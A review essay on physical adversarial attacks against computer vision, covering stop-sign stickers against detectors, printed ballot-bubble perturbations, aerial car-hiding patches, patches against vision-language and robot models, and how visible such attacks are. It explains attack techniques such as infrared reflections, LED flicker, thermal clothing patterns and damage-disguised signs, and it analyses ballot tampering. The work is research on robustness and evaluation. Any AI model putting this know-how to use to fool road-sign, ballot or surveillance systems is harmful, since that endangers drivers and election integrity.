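In July 2017, it was unclear whether physical adversarial examples could fool a detector in a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that they probably could not, because a car sees a sign from many distances and a pattern that works at one will fail at others. They reasoned that if the detector is right in most frames, a majority vote across frames will correct the rest.

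They printed stop signs altered by three standard digital attacks, with a large perturbation limit of 51 brightness levels, and photographed the prints from two distances. The table shows how often the YOLO detector found the sign when the attack had targeted it.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative version of the same method | 29% | 27% |
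| L-BFGS, an older optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

At the longer distance, the attacks had no visible effect. Lu and colleagues also drove towards altered signs with a camera in the car. The detector labelled one sign "sports ball" in two frames, and they attributed even that to ordinary error.

The evidence was limited because the detector missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. One set of signs, which carried a single-step attack on a classifier, also contradicted the simple version of the argument. YOLO found 47% of these signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues thought this pattern worked better from farther away because it was coarser. They also acknowledged that their attack on the detector was inefficient because it targeted some outputs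 unrelated to stop signs. The most important limitation was that they had optimised each pattern for a single view. They ended by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that worked in most conditions.

#### Two replies, both about classifiers

Athalye and colleagues showed that an adversarial pattern can survive changes of viewpoint, first with altered flat images and then, in October 2017, with the 3D-printed turtle. The turtle did not settle whether such a pattern would fool a car's vision system, because the classifier only had to label the turtle, not find it in a scene. The simulated views also covered every rotation, but the farthest was only 20% farther away than the nearest.

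Eykholt and colleagues tested distance much more thoroughly, from 5 to 40 feet. Stickers in an abstract pattern made one classifier output the intended speed limit from all 15 positions, and a similar design worked from 12 of the 15 against a second classifier. The researchers then filmed the signs from a moving car and checked every tenth frame. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second, so a majority vote across the frames would not have corrected the errors.

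However, the researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) seized on this in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the other group's own pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool:

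- Close cropping and resizing make a distant sign look much like a near one, so they remove most of the variation the stickers were supposed to survive.
- A detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern appears in a different part of the box each time.
- The classifiers received only 32×32 pixels, whereas each of YOLO's predictions drew on at least 64×64.
- A detector can also use the sign's surroundings.

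The second point was only partly right. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers still produced the chosen label in 70% of cases against one classifier and 60% against the other. The detector test showed only that stickers optimised for Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers did not transfer to those detectors. It did not test stickers optimised for a detector, and Lu and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming detectors were immune.

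#### Attacks on detectors

In December 2017, the sceptics Lu and colleagues reported fooling a detector themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They created patterns by lowering Faster R-CNN's average confidence in the stop sign over many video frames, much as EOT averages over simulated views. Three of their patterns worked reliably when pasted into videos. When printed, two worked only occasionally, and the third was so strong that it greatly changed the sign's appearance.

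Even the third depended on the background. In front of trees, the detector missed a bright version of this sign in 34 of 35 frames, although it found a smaller unaltered sign in 29 of 35. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 22 of 24 close-up frames. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed, and the group concluded that a detector's search for bounding boxes acts as a natural defence.

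The same month, Eykholt's group reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that small stickers could fool YOLO after all. *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN and made it identify stop signs as other objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), also from Eykholt's group, provided the fullest evidence, using a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers optimised against YOLO v2. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

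| Attack | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Two stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN, not used in the optimisation | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results refuted the claim that moving cameras protect detectors, at least when the attacker has the detector's weights. They also contradicted the finding that small stickers mostly fail. Outdoors, the majority vote would have failed to protect YOLO v2 if it had counted every frame equally, but it would have protected Faster R-CNN.

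Lu and colleagues were right about several narrower points. Ordinary digital attacks lost their effect when the camera moved away, and an attack that fooled a classifier did not necessarily fool a detector. The successful attacks all used conspicuous changes.

### What a physical attacker gains

Despite these difficulties, physical attacks have the advantage that the attacker never has to touch the device. *ShapeShifter* gives this as the main reason to study them, since attackers rarely control a vision system from the inside. Someone with a printer and a few minutes beside a road sign doesn't need malware or access to the car's data link. Signing the images does not stop the attack, because the sign is altered before the camera captures it.

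One object, such as a sticker, can also affect every camera that passes it at no extra cost, whereas an attacker who edits frames inside a car has to break into each car separately. But different cars may use different models, and an attack can be much weaker on a model it was not made for, as the outdoor result for Faster R-CNN shows.

The effect can last as long as the object stays in place. The robots in *TRAP* plan only one or a few movements before taking a new picture, so an attacker who altered a single frame would soon lose control. A patch on the table appears in every new picture. In 15 trials with a real robot arm, the patch changed the plan at least once in 13, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only five. Some failures occurred when the arm moved so far that the scene no longer resembled the images used to optimise the patch.

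A printed pattern also can't be changed once it is in place. If the model changes or the pattern doesn't work, the attacker has to print another one and go back to replace it. An attacker with a projector can change the pattern at any time, but the attack works only while the projector is on, and bright surrounding light can wash the pattern out.

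## How much of an attack survives printing and photographing

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues measured how well digital attacks survive being printed and photographed. They did not adapt their perturbations to this process, so the experiment tests ordinary digital attacks. They printed clean and altered images in pairs and photographed the pages with a phone, without carefully controlling the light, angle or distance. Software then cropped and straightened each picture, and the classifier Inception v3 labelled both the digital images and the photographs.

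They summarised the losses as a destruction rate:

destruction rate = images the model gets right again after photographing ÷ images on which the digital attack worked.

A digital attack succeeds if the model labels the clean file correctly and the altered file wrongly. The destruction rate is the share of these successful attacks that fail once the altered file is printed and photographed. If 50 attacks succeed and the model labels 10 of the 50 photographs correctly, the destruction rate is 20%. The table compares three attacks with the same l∞ budget of 16 brightness levels, each tested on about 100 randomly chosen images.

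| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Accuracy on photographs of clean images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Photographing the printed images reversed the attacks' order of effectiveness. The attack that aimed for the least likely label fooled the model on almost every file, but it lowered accuracy on photographs by only 11 percentage points. Photographing undid an eighth of the one-step attack's successes, but accuracy stayed at 36% because the model also misclassified some photographs whose files it had labelled correctly.

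The one-step method changes nearly every pixel by the full 16 levels. Attacks with many steps adjust pixels in relation to one another and can change many of them by less. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that photographing destroys this fine adjustment. In a second test, they used only images on which the digital attack had produced a confident error. With the many-step attacks, these images fooled the model less often after photographing than randomly chosen images did, which supports their explanation.

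### Ballots on paper

A scanner holds distance, angle and lighting almost constant, so scanning printed pages comes closer to measuring the effect of printing alone. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 altered images of ballot bubbles. They started from 1,000 bubbles, half blank and half filled, and ran six attacks with six budgets each against four models. The models were a linear classifier (SVM), two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and a transformer (CaiT).

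Three of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, under the l∞, l2 and l1 norms. The other three change only a few pixels. The table gives robust accuracy before and after printing, at perturbation budgets that a panel of election-security experts judged unnoticeable.

| Attack and budget | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 16/255 | 0.500 → 0.583 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.500 → 0.540 |
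| l2, 2 | 0.500 → 0.552 | 0.000 → 0.946 | 0.000 → 0.989 | 0.498 → 0.503 |
| l1, 20 | 0.500 → 0.603 | 0.500 → 0.708 | 0.000 → 0.971 | 0.499 → 0.501 |
| l0, one pixel | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.889 → 1.000 | 0.998 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| l0 with l∞, 20 pixels by 64/255 | 1.000 → 0.960 | 0.537 → 1.000 | 0.500 → 1.000 | 0.997 → 0.919 |
| l0 with a limit based on local contrast, one pixel | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.500 → 0.999 | 0.558 → 0.975 | 0.930 → 0.963 |

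An l∞ attack made VGG-16 and ResNet-20 misclassify every digital image but had no effect on either model after the images were printed. The attack worked almost as well against CaiT on printed images as on digital ones.

#### What a score of 0.5 means

Kamal and colleagues point out that a model often classifies every blank bubble as filled and every filled bubble correctly. With 500 of each, its robust accuracy is exactly 0.5. That score can mean complete success for someone who tampers with ballots before voters receive them, because they can only alter blank bubbles.

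If both models read all the filled bubbles correctly, CaiT's printed score of 0.540 under the l∞ attack means that it misread 460 of the 500 blank ones, or 92%. VGG-16's 0.708 under the l1 attack means that it misread 292, or 58%.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) reported separate results for blank bubbles, from an earlier experiment with different training data. At an l∞ budget of 16/255, all six models misread every blank bubble in the digital images. After printing, the SVM still misread all of them and CaiT misread 86%, while ResNet-20 misread 4% and VGG-16 none. They concluded that a model's robustness on digital images did not predict its resilience on paper.

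#### Printing raises the budget an attack needs

Stronger l∞ perturbations did survive printing in Kamal and colleagues' tests at other budgets, so the jump from 0.000 to 1.000 does not mean that printing removes them all. The next table gives the smallest tested budget at which a model misclassified at least a quarter of the images. "≤" marks cases in which the lowest budget tested was already enough.

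| Model | l∞, digital | l∞, printed | l2, digital | l2, printed | l1, digital | l1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 8/255 | 16/255 | ≤1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| SVM | ≤4/255 | 16/255 | ≤1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| VGG-16 | 8/255 | 64/255 | 2 | 3 | ≤2 | 20 |
| ResNet-20 | ≤4/255 | 64/255 | ≤1 | 5 | ≤2 | 200 |

Under the l∞ norm, printing doubled the perturbation budget needed against CaiT and multiplied it by at least 16 against ResNet-20. The panel's budget of 16/255 happens to lie between the budgets needed for these two models after printing, which is why the first table shows attacks either surviving printing or failing.

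How laser printers produce grey helps explain why faint changes disappear. They can only print a black dot or leave the paper white, so they imitate grey by mixing the two, a technique called dithering. In Mahmood and colleagues' set-up, each image pixel covered a block of 6×6 printer dots. If the printer treated each block separately, it could produce 37 shades, about 7 brightness levels apart. A change of 4 levels would then often make no difference, and a change of 16 would add or remove about two dots. This is only a rough estimate, because real dithering also spreads dots across neighbouring blocks.

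#### Which attack prints best

Kamal and colleagues conclude that the l1 attack is the most effective on paper against three of the four models, and the l2 attack against the SVM. Digitally, l2 and l∞ were the most effective. Only the VGG-16 result strongly supports the claim about l1. Against CaiT, l1 beat l2 by two images in 1,000. ResNet-20 scored 0.976 on clean prints and 0.971 under the l1 attack, so no attack had much effect on it at these budgets.

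Differences of a few points may also come from the prints themselves. VGG-16 scored higher on images altered by the l∞ attack (1.000) than on clean ones (0.972), though an attack should not raise a model's score. CaiT scored 0.994 on clean prints and about 0.9 on prints from the attack that changes 20 pixels, whether each pixel could change by 4 levels or by 64, so something other than the size of the perturbation probably lowered those scores.

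The ranking also depends on the budgets. In the panel, the l0 attack could change only one pixel, and it failed against every model. With 20 pixels, it left ResNet-20 at 0.644 after printing, lower than any attack in the first table. This fits the dithering explanation, since a pixel that changes from white to black is much easier to print than a slight change of grey.

Kamal and colleagues compared each printed perturbation with its digital original using three standard measures of similarity, and none of them predicted whether the attack worked. The one-pixel attack had the smallest average error (0.054) and the highest structural similarity (0.481) but had no effect. The l1 attack scored worse on both (0.069 and 0.415). These measures count every pixel equally, whereas a model responds to some changes much more than to others. In the four-pixel example, a camera could alter most of the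 pattern and still leave the part that affects the score.

#### The missing denoiser test

The digital and printed tests differed in denoising as well as printing. Both groups passed the scans through a denoiser, a neural network that cleans up an image before the classifier receives it. Mahmood and colleagues needed one because their models classified fewer than 90% of clean scans correctly without it. The digital tests appear to have left it out, since both papers describe it as a step for scans only.

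A denoiser can also remove adversarial noise. The change from 0.000 to 1.000 therefore measures the combined effect of printing, scanning and denoising, and these effects cannot be separated using the published results. Running the digital adversarial images through the denoiser without printing them would show how much denoising contributes. Scanning the printed images without denoising them would also help, and this seems practical in the 2026 study because all four models read at least 93.6% of clean scans correctly without the denoiser.

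The attackers in both studies also optimised against the classifier alone. Mahmood and colleagues note that a future attacker could include the denoiser in the calculation. The attacker could also simulate dithering. In the four-pixel example, knowing about the blur let the attacker regain half of the lost effect. The printed scores therefore fairly measure an attack that ignores the printer and the denoiser, but they may overstate how well the system would resist an attacker who planned for both.

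### Patches on and around cars

Even among attacks designed for printing, the one that works better digitally can work worse once printed. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector in aerial images. They optimised either a rectangular patch for the car's roof or three long strips for the ground around it. They used EOT-style variation in size, rotation and colour, and penalised unprintable colours and abrupt changes between pixels.

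The table gives the percentage fall in objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The software results compare the same photograph with and without a patch. The outdoor results compare the average score across video frames of a car with the patch to the average across frames without it. They come from two parked cars in sunlight on one street.

| Pattern | In software | Grey car outdoors | White car outdoors |
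|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, on the roof | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Optimised, around the car | 81.4% | 57.1% | 25.2% |
| Random, on the roof | 29.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random, around the car | 22.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The roof patch lost none of its effect outdoors, but the strips lost much of theirs. On the white car, the strips did little better than random strips had done in software.

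*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the same order in software, with falls of 72.59% for the roof patch and 85.51% for the strips. Its outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, as Woo and Lee acknowledge in the table caption, so the two papers share a single outdoor experiment.

Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, which is easy to control perfectly in software but not when laying paper on a road. The roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by shifting the strips slightly in software and measuring how much of the effect is lost.

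The reversal also depends on the choice of measure. Woo and Lee report mean average precision for their software tests too, and by that measure the roof patch was already slightly more effective than the strips. The patch reduced the detector's score from 56.22 to 5.98, and the strips reduced it to 7.46. Neither paper gives an outdoor figure for this measure.

The two measures also give different results for simulated weather. Patches optimised with simulated rain, fog and snow mostly reduced objectness less than patches optimised without it, and both groups concluded that simulating weather does not help. In Woo and Lee's results, however, the patches optimised with weather gave lower average precision in all six comparisons. Du and colleagues printed only the patches optimised without weather, because those had done better in software, so they may not have tested a stronger design physically.

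The car's location mattered as much as the patch's placement. A roof patch on the white car in sunlight lowered objectness by 71.5% on the street but by only 25.4% in a car park, where a drone filmed from a greater height. Du and colleagues had optimised a separate patch for each site, so the difference could be due to the patch, the height or the surroundings.

### Whether software results predict physical ones

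The ballot results suggest that digital tests are better at ruling attacks out than at ranking those that work. The first ballot table contains 24 combinations of model and attack. In the digital tests, 16 of them reduced robust accuracy to 0.56 or lower. After printing, seven of these 16 still reduced it to 0.71 or lower, while the other nine left it at 0.946 or higher. The eight combinations that had little effect digitally also had little effect on paper. We would expect this from Pierazzi and colleagues' first result, that a physical attack can exist only where a digital one does.

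Rankings of defences may carry over better from software to print. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test of defences against 30 printed patches, photographed at several distances and angles and under five levels of light. Defences that did well in software generally did well here too. The exception was PAD, which finds and removes patches. It fell behind many other defences because it mistook people for patches. The patches weakened with distance, and the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% over nine metres.

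Some researchers have built tests that fall between purely digital evaluations and outdoor trials. *AdvScene* (2026) evaluates a fixed patch in a computer reconstruction of a real scene, which lets researchers change the viewpoint while keeping everything else the same. Bagley and colleagues put life-size cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed each patch on a screen, so that every patch had the same position and size. They argue that many physical tests report isolated successes, or success rates on videos too different to compare.

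| Type of test | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into photographs | The model's response to the pattern | Printing, real light and a new exposure by the camera |
| Patch in a reconstructed scene | Controlled changes of viewpoint | Real ink and a real sensor |
| Print or screen in a laboratory | A real pattern and a real camera | Weather, uncontrolled light, often movement |
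| Field test | Everything present on the day | Exact repetition, and often a control pattern |

A more realistic test doesn't always provide stronger evidence. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a 12.1% success rate in simulation for printed patterns seen from almost directly above. The physical test, which used a die-cast model car under indoor lighting, showed only that the true rate was probably no higher than 13.3%. The attack may therefore have lost none of its effectiveness in the physical test, or much of it. Reliably detecting a fall from 12% to 6% would take roughly 350 independent trials in each setting, and consecutive video frames are not independent.

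### Eleven models and a grey square

The same decal study found that much of the reported success of attacks on aerial detectors comes from covering the target, which any object of similar size would do. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) includes a control for this effect. It compares six object detectors with five small vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and can return a box around the requested object.

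Liang and colleagues optimised a patch for each model, with full access to its weights, and pasted it onto the middle of a person in each photograph. Despite the paper's title, they did not print or photograph anything. They explain that "physical" describes the attacker they have in mind, someone wearing a printed pattern.

Their control is a plain grey square of the same size in the same place. An attack counts only on images where the model still finds the person behind the grey square:

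cASR = (1/|G|) Σ_{i∈G} fᵢ.

Here cASR stands for conditional attack success rate, G is the set of images that pass the grey test, and fᵢ is 1 if the model fails to place a box on the person when the adversarial patch replaces the grey one. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

Suppose a model finds the person in 95 photographs without a patch and in 80 of those with a grey square. With the adversarial patch, it misses the person in the same 15 photographs and in 60 more. The ordinary success rate is 75/95, or 79%, which includes failures that any cover would cause. Subtracting the grey-square failures gives 60/95, or 63%, which assumes the pattern could not have affected those 15 photographs. The conditional rate, which counts only the 80 photographs where the model still finds the person with the grey square, is 60/80, or 75%.

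The table gives results for six of the eleven models. The familiar photographs come from the collections that Liang and colleagues used to optimise the patches, and the street scenes come from Waymo's driving data. "No box" is the part of each rate that comes from cases where the model returned no box.

| Model | Type | Familiar photographs | No box | Street scenes | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
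| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| YOLO-World | Detector | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

Both types include vulnerable and fairly resistant models. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how a model outputs bounding boxes. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin a box with a special token, so a patch can remove the box by making that token unlikely. Qwen3-VL and MiniCPM-V write the coordinates as ordinary text, so the patch can only move the box.

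The low failure rates for these two text-writing models depend heavily on how they are tested. When Liang and colleagues required a 90% overlap instead of 50%, Qwen3-VL's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. When they reworded the request but kept the patch the same, MiniCPM-V's rose from 9.2% to 42.7%. InternVL3's fell from 57.7% to 28.0% with different wording. A ranking based on one prompt and one threshold is therefore weak evidence about which model is safest, even when the patch is digital.

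The grey square is also an imperfect control. InternVL3 detected about 276 of the 999 pedestrians in the street scenes without a patch but 305 with the grey square, so the square sometimes helped detection. Comparing a patch with a plain square doesn't isolate how much of the patch's effect any colourful pattern would have had. The random patterns that Du and colleagues used in software are a better control for this, and a test could include both random patterns and a grey square.

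To prepare the patches for real use, Liang and colleagues varied the patches' rotation by up to 20 degrees and brightness by up to 10%, and penalised unprintable colours and abrupt changes. They did not simulate blur or the colour shifts that printing causes. One of the benchmark's photograph collections does include real printed patterns, on adversarial T-shirts that other researchers had designed against older detectors. Each of the eleven models found at least 95% of the people wearing these shirts.

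## Who can notice the attack

Papers often call an attack "stealthy" without saying what someone would have to notice to catch it. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei and colleagues define a stealthy attack as one that is either hard for an observer to notice or imperceptible to the eye, which are different standards. People may also notice a change but not report it if it seems to have an innocent cause.

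| Standard | What happens when someone looks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | They can't tell the altered version from the original, even if they search for a difference | A photograph in which every pixel has shifted by one brightness level |
| Inconspicuous | They could see the change but pay it no attention | Slight speckling inside a ballot bubble |
| Plausible | They notice the change but assume an innocent cause | Stickers on a stop sign that look like graffiti |

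Whether an attack is noticed also depends on who is looking. A person at the scene sees the object itself, usually in passing. A person who reviews the recording sees only what the camera captured, but can pause and zoom in. A detection program can detect what neither person can see, such as a one-level change to a signed image.

### Why a small norm is only a proxy

Many studies of digital attacks don't test whether people notice the change. They set a small perturbation budget and assume that people won't. Guesmi and colleagues describe the l0, l2 and l∞ norms as approximations of the difference a person perceives, but the approximation can fail in both directions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible but has a large norm, while removing a few important edges can change what people see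 even though the norm is small. In an extreme case, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, but the picture looks the same.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a direct test of whether the l1 norm matches human perception. If it did, any two barely noticeable changes to a picture would have the same l1 size. The researchers altered pictures in several ways, found the point at which participants just noticed each change, and compared the changes' l1 sizes. The results counted against the l1 norm, and similar comparisons counted against l0, l2 and l∞.

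People also agree with one another about how similar images look more closely than they agree with a mathematical norm. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people judged which altered images looked most like an original. On average, participants differed from one another by less than one choice and from the l1 ranking by more than one, which is a modest gap from a small group.

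A small enough budget will hide any change, but no single number is the threshold. Kamal and colleagues cite 8/255 as the standard "imperceivable" l∞ budget for CIFAR-10. Yet *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used an image altered at 8/255 to show 330 participants what a highly perturbed image looks like, and one altered at 1/255 as the minimal example. The two studies used different pictures, and visibility depends on the picture, the pattern and the screen as well as the budget.

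### What viewers detect

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports two viewer tests of M-Attack-V2, a digital attack on models that interpret images and text. In one, participants knew that some of the 50 images they saw were altered, and labelled each one as altered or clean. They flagged 42% of the altered images when the attack could change pixel values by up to 16 brightness levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8.

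These percentages mean little without the false-alarm rate. Viewers who flag 42% of the altered images are guessing if they also flag 42% of the clean ones, but they can see many of the changes if they flag only 2% of the clean ones. At the lower budget, participants also made more mistakes on clean images, which suggests they were guessing more.

The other test compared four attacks with the same l∞ budget of 16. Ten participants each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images made by AnyAttack, 54% of those made by SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those made by each of two versions of M-Attack. Attacks with the same budget can therefore differ greatly in how visible they are.

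However, the 30% figure depends on which other attacks were in the study, so it does not mean that the remaining 70% would pass unnoticed. The researchers told participants that exactly half of the 40 images were altered, when in fact all of them were. Since everyone had to pick 20, the four rates had to average 50%. Replacing AnyAttack with a subtler attack would have raised the rates for the others, even if their images stayed the same.

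#### Showing that two sets of images look alike

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalence test to check whether altered images look as real as unaltered ones. The test requires positive evidence that any difference is small. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because the study may have had too few viewers to detect one. Each participant rates 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes only if the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points between the average ratings, in either direction.

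Suppose the real images score 0.1 points higher on average. If the uncertainty is ±0.05, the true gap is between 0.05 and 0.15, and the attack passes the equivalence test. With an uncertainty of ±0.3, the true gap could be from −0.2 to 0.4. An ordinary test would then find no significant difference, but the attack would fail the equivalence test.

Fazlija's group tested six attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks recolour parts of a photograph, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. None of the six limits the norm of its pixel changes, and none produced images that passed as unaltered. The AI model GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from only four of the attacks, so it could serve as a first screen but not replace human viewers.

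*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced cAdv, one of the recolouring attacks, and reported large changes without a notable loss of user preference. Both findings can be true, because people may like a recoloured photograph as much as the original and still suspect that someone has edited it. Fazlija and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, which forced every attack to make larger changes. The same methods might be harder to see against an ordinary classifier.

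#### The ballot panel

Kamal and colleagues had six US election-security experts set the budget for each attack by majority vote. The experts examined printed examples of every attack against all four models, as a voter would see them, rather than image files.

Kamal and colleagues call the chosen levels "imperceivable", but their stated aim is that a voter who inspects the ballot should not think anyone has filled it in or tampered with it. That is closer to "inconspicuous", since the voter has no clean ballot to compare it with. The method is also coarse. Four of the six experts were enough to accept a change, so the other two could have noticed it. For the attack that alters single pixels, the options went from one pixel straight to ten, and the real threshold could lie anywhere between them.

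The number of viewers also matters. If an attacker altered 20,000 ballots and one voter in 1,000 noticed something odd, 20 people could complain. A group of six experts is too small to measure a rate that low.

### Must a physical attack be conspicuous?

Wei and colleagues argue that physical attacks need strong perturbations because a sensor has to capture them under real conditions. Many published designs are easy to see. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 126 people to rate the naturalness of cars in 2,688 pictures from a driving simulator, using a five-point scale. The cars were unaltered, had harmless painted designs, or carried one of five adversarial patterns. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77.

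The same group surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that called their attacks natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 included no experiment to support the claim, and only five included a test of it on people.

The camera must register the change, but a person nearby may not see it, because cameras and eyes respond differently to the timing and wavelength of light.

#### Flicker

Sayles and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit an object with LED lamps that flickered too fast for people at the scene to notice. A rolling-shutter camera records the flicker as stripes across the object. The researchers optimised the flicker so that the stripes would produce a label of their choice, which succeeded in up to 84% of cases. The light falls on the scene and, unlike the laser described earlier, does not have to shine into the lens.

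#### Infrared reflections

In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser at traffic signs. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records its reflection as part of the sign. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of indoor tests with a stationary camera and at least 80.5% of outdoor tests with a moving vehicle.

The group also built a detector that uses the physical properties of these reflections, and it caught 96% of the attacks. A program can therefore detect an attack that a person standing beside the sign would miss.

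#### Thermal patches inside clothing

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, attached cold material in a pattern of curved lines to an inner garment and covered it with an outer one. A passer-by sees ordinary clothes, but a thermal camera records the pattern. The attack succeeded if a thermal image classifier labelled the wearer as anything but a person, which happened in 70.76% of sampled video frames indoors and 73.96% outdoors. The frames came from one short video of each setting, so they are not independent trials.

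Hu and colleagues say they did not try to hide the pattern from the camera. A guard watching the thermal feed would see a person with a strange grid on their clothes. The flicker and infrared attacks have the same weakness, since anyone who reviews the recording can see the stripes or the reflection.

#### Faint ink

The attack on printed ballots is a counterexample that needs no special light. After printing and scanning, noise that the expert panel had accepted still made three of the four models misread many bubbles. Viewing conditions hardly vary in a scanner, so a faint pattern has to withstand much less variation there than on a road sign. Physical attacks need conspicuous changes mainly because viewing conditions are uncontrolled, which is true of many such attacks but not all.

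### Visible changes with an innocent explanation

An attacker can also leave the change in plain view and make it look ordinary. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) disguise changes to road signs as rust, cracks, peeling paint and dirt. They trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs. The generator represents a style of damage as a list of numbers. The attack tries random variations of that list, keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and allows larger variations until the label changes. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights.

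The researchers asked 32 people to rate pictures of signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17 and the adversarially damaged ones 3.66. Two earlier attacks scored much lower, 2.17 for laser beams and 1.66 for shadows.

Irshad and colleagues say their signs look nearly as realistic as real ones. The gap of 0.51 points is small compared with those for the other attacks, but more than twice the 0.2 points that Fazlija's group allowed on another five-point scale. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. The statistical test in the wear-and-tear study showed only that ratings differed among the four kinds of picture, not that any two kinds were equivalent. Signs with real damage would be the most useful control, because the attack imitates them.

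The ratings apply to pictures on a screen. For the physical test, Irshad and colleagues printed altered speed limit signs and showed example indoor and outdoor photographs of them that the classifier mislabelled. Someone standing next to such a sign might notice that the rust was printed.

#### Ordinary-looking pictures near a robot

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that look like normal pictures but interfere with robots controlled by vision-language-action models. The attack uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in many small steps. It adds some noise to a harmless picture and then removes it, adjusting the image at each step to make the robot more likely to perform a chosen action, such as staying still. Each step also moves the image part of the way back towards the harmless version.

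Han's group tested the patches on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The attacker could see only the robot's actions, not the model's internals. The table gives the share of tasks that one model, OpenVLA, failed to complete.

| What was in view | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% |
| Harmless picture | 39.5% |
| Attack patch designed with a model trained in simulation | 86.0% |
| Attack patch designed with a model trained on real robot data | 79.3% |

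The harmless picture is the right baseline, because any unfamiliar object on the table can disrupt the robot. Han and colleagues label the last kind of patch "physical", but these results also come from simulation. In a separate test, they placed a printed patch in front of a real robot arm, which stopped when the patch came into view and resumed when someone removed it.

Han and colleagues assessed these patches with six computed measures and had no human viewers rate them. One of the measures, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two images' brightness, contrast and local patterns. In the study of simulated cars, SSIM had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. On 504 real photographs, the correlation was 0.36. LPIPS, a popular measure that compares images using a neural network, had a correlation of only 0.11 on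 the simulated cars.

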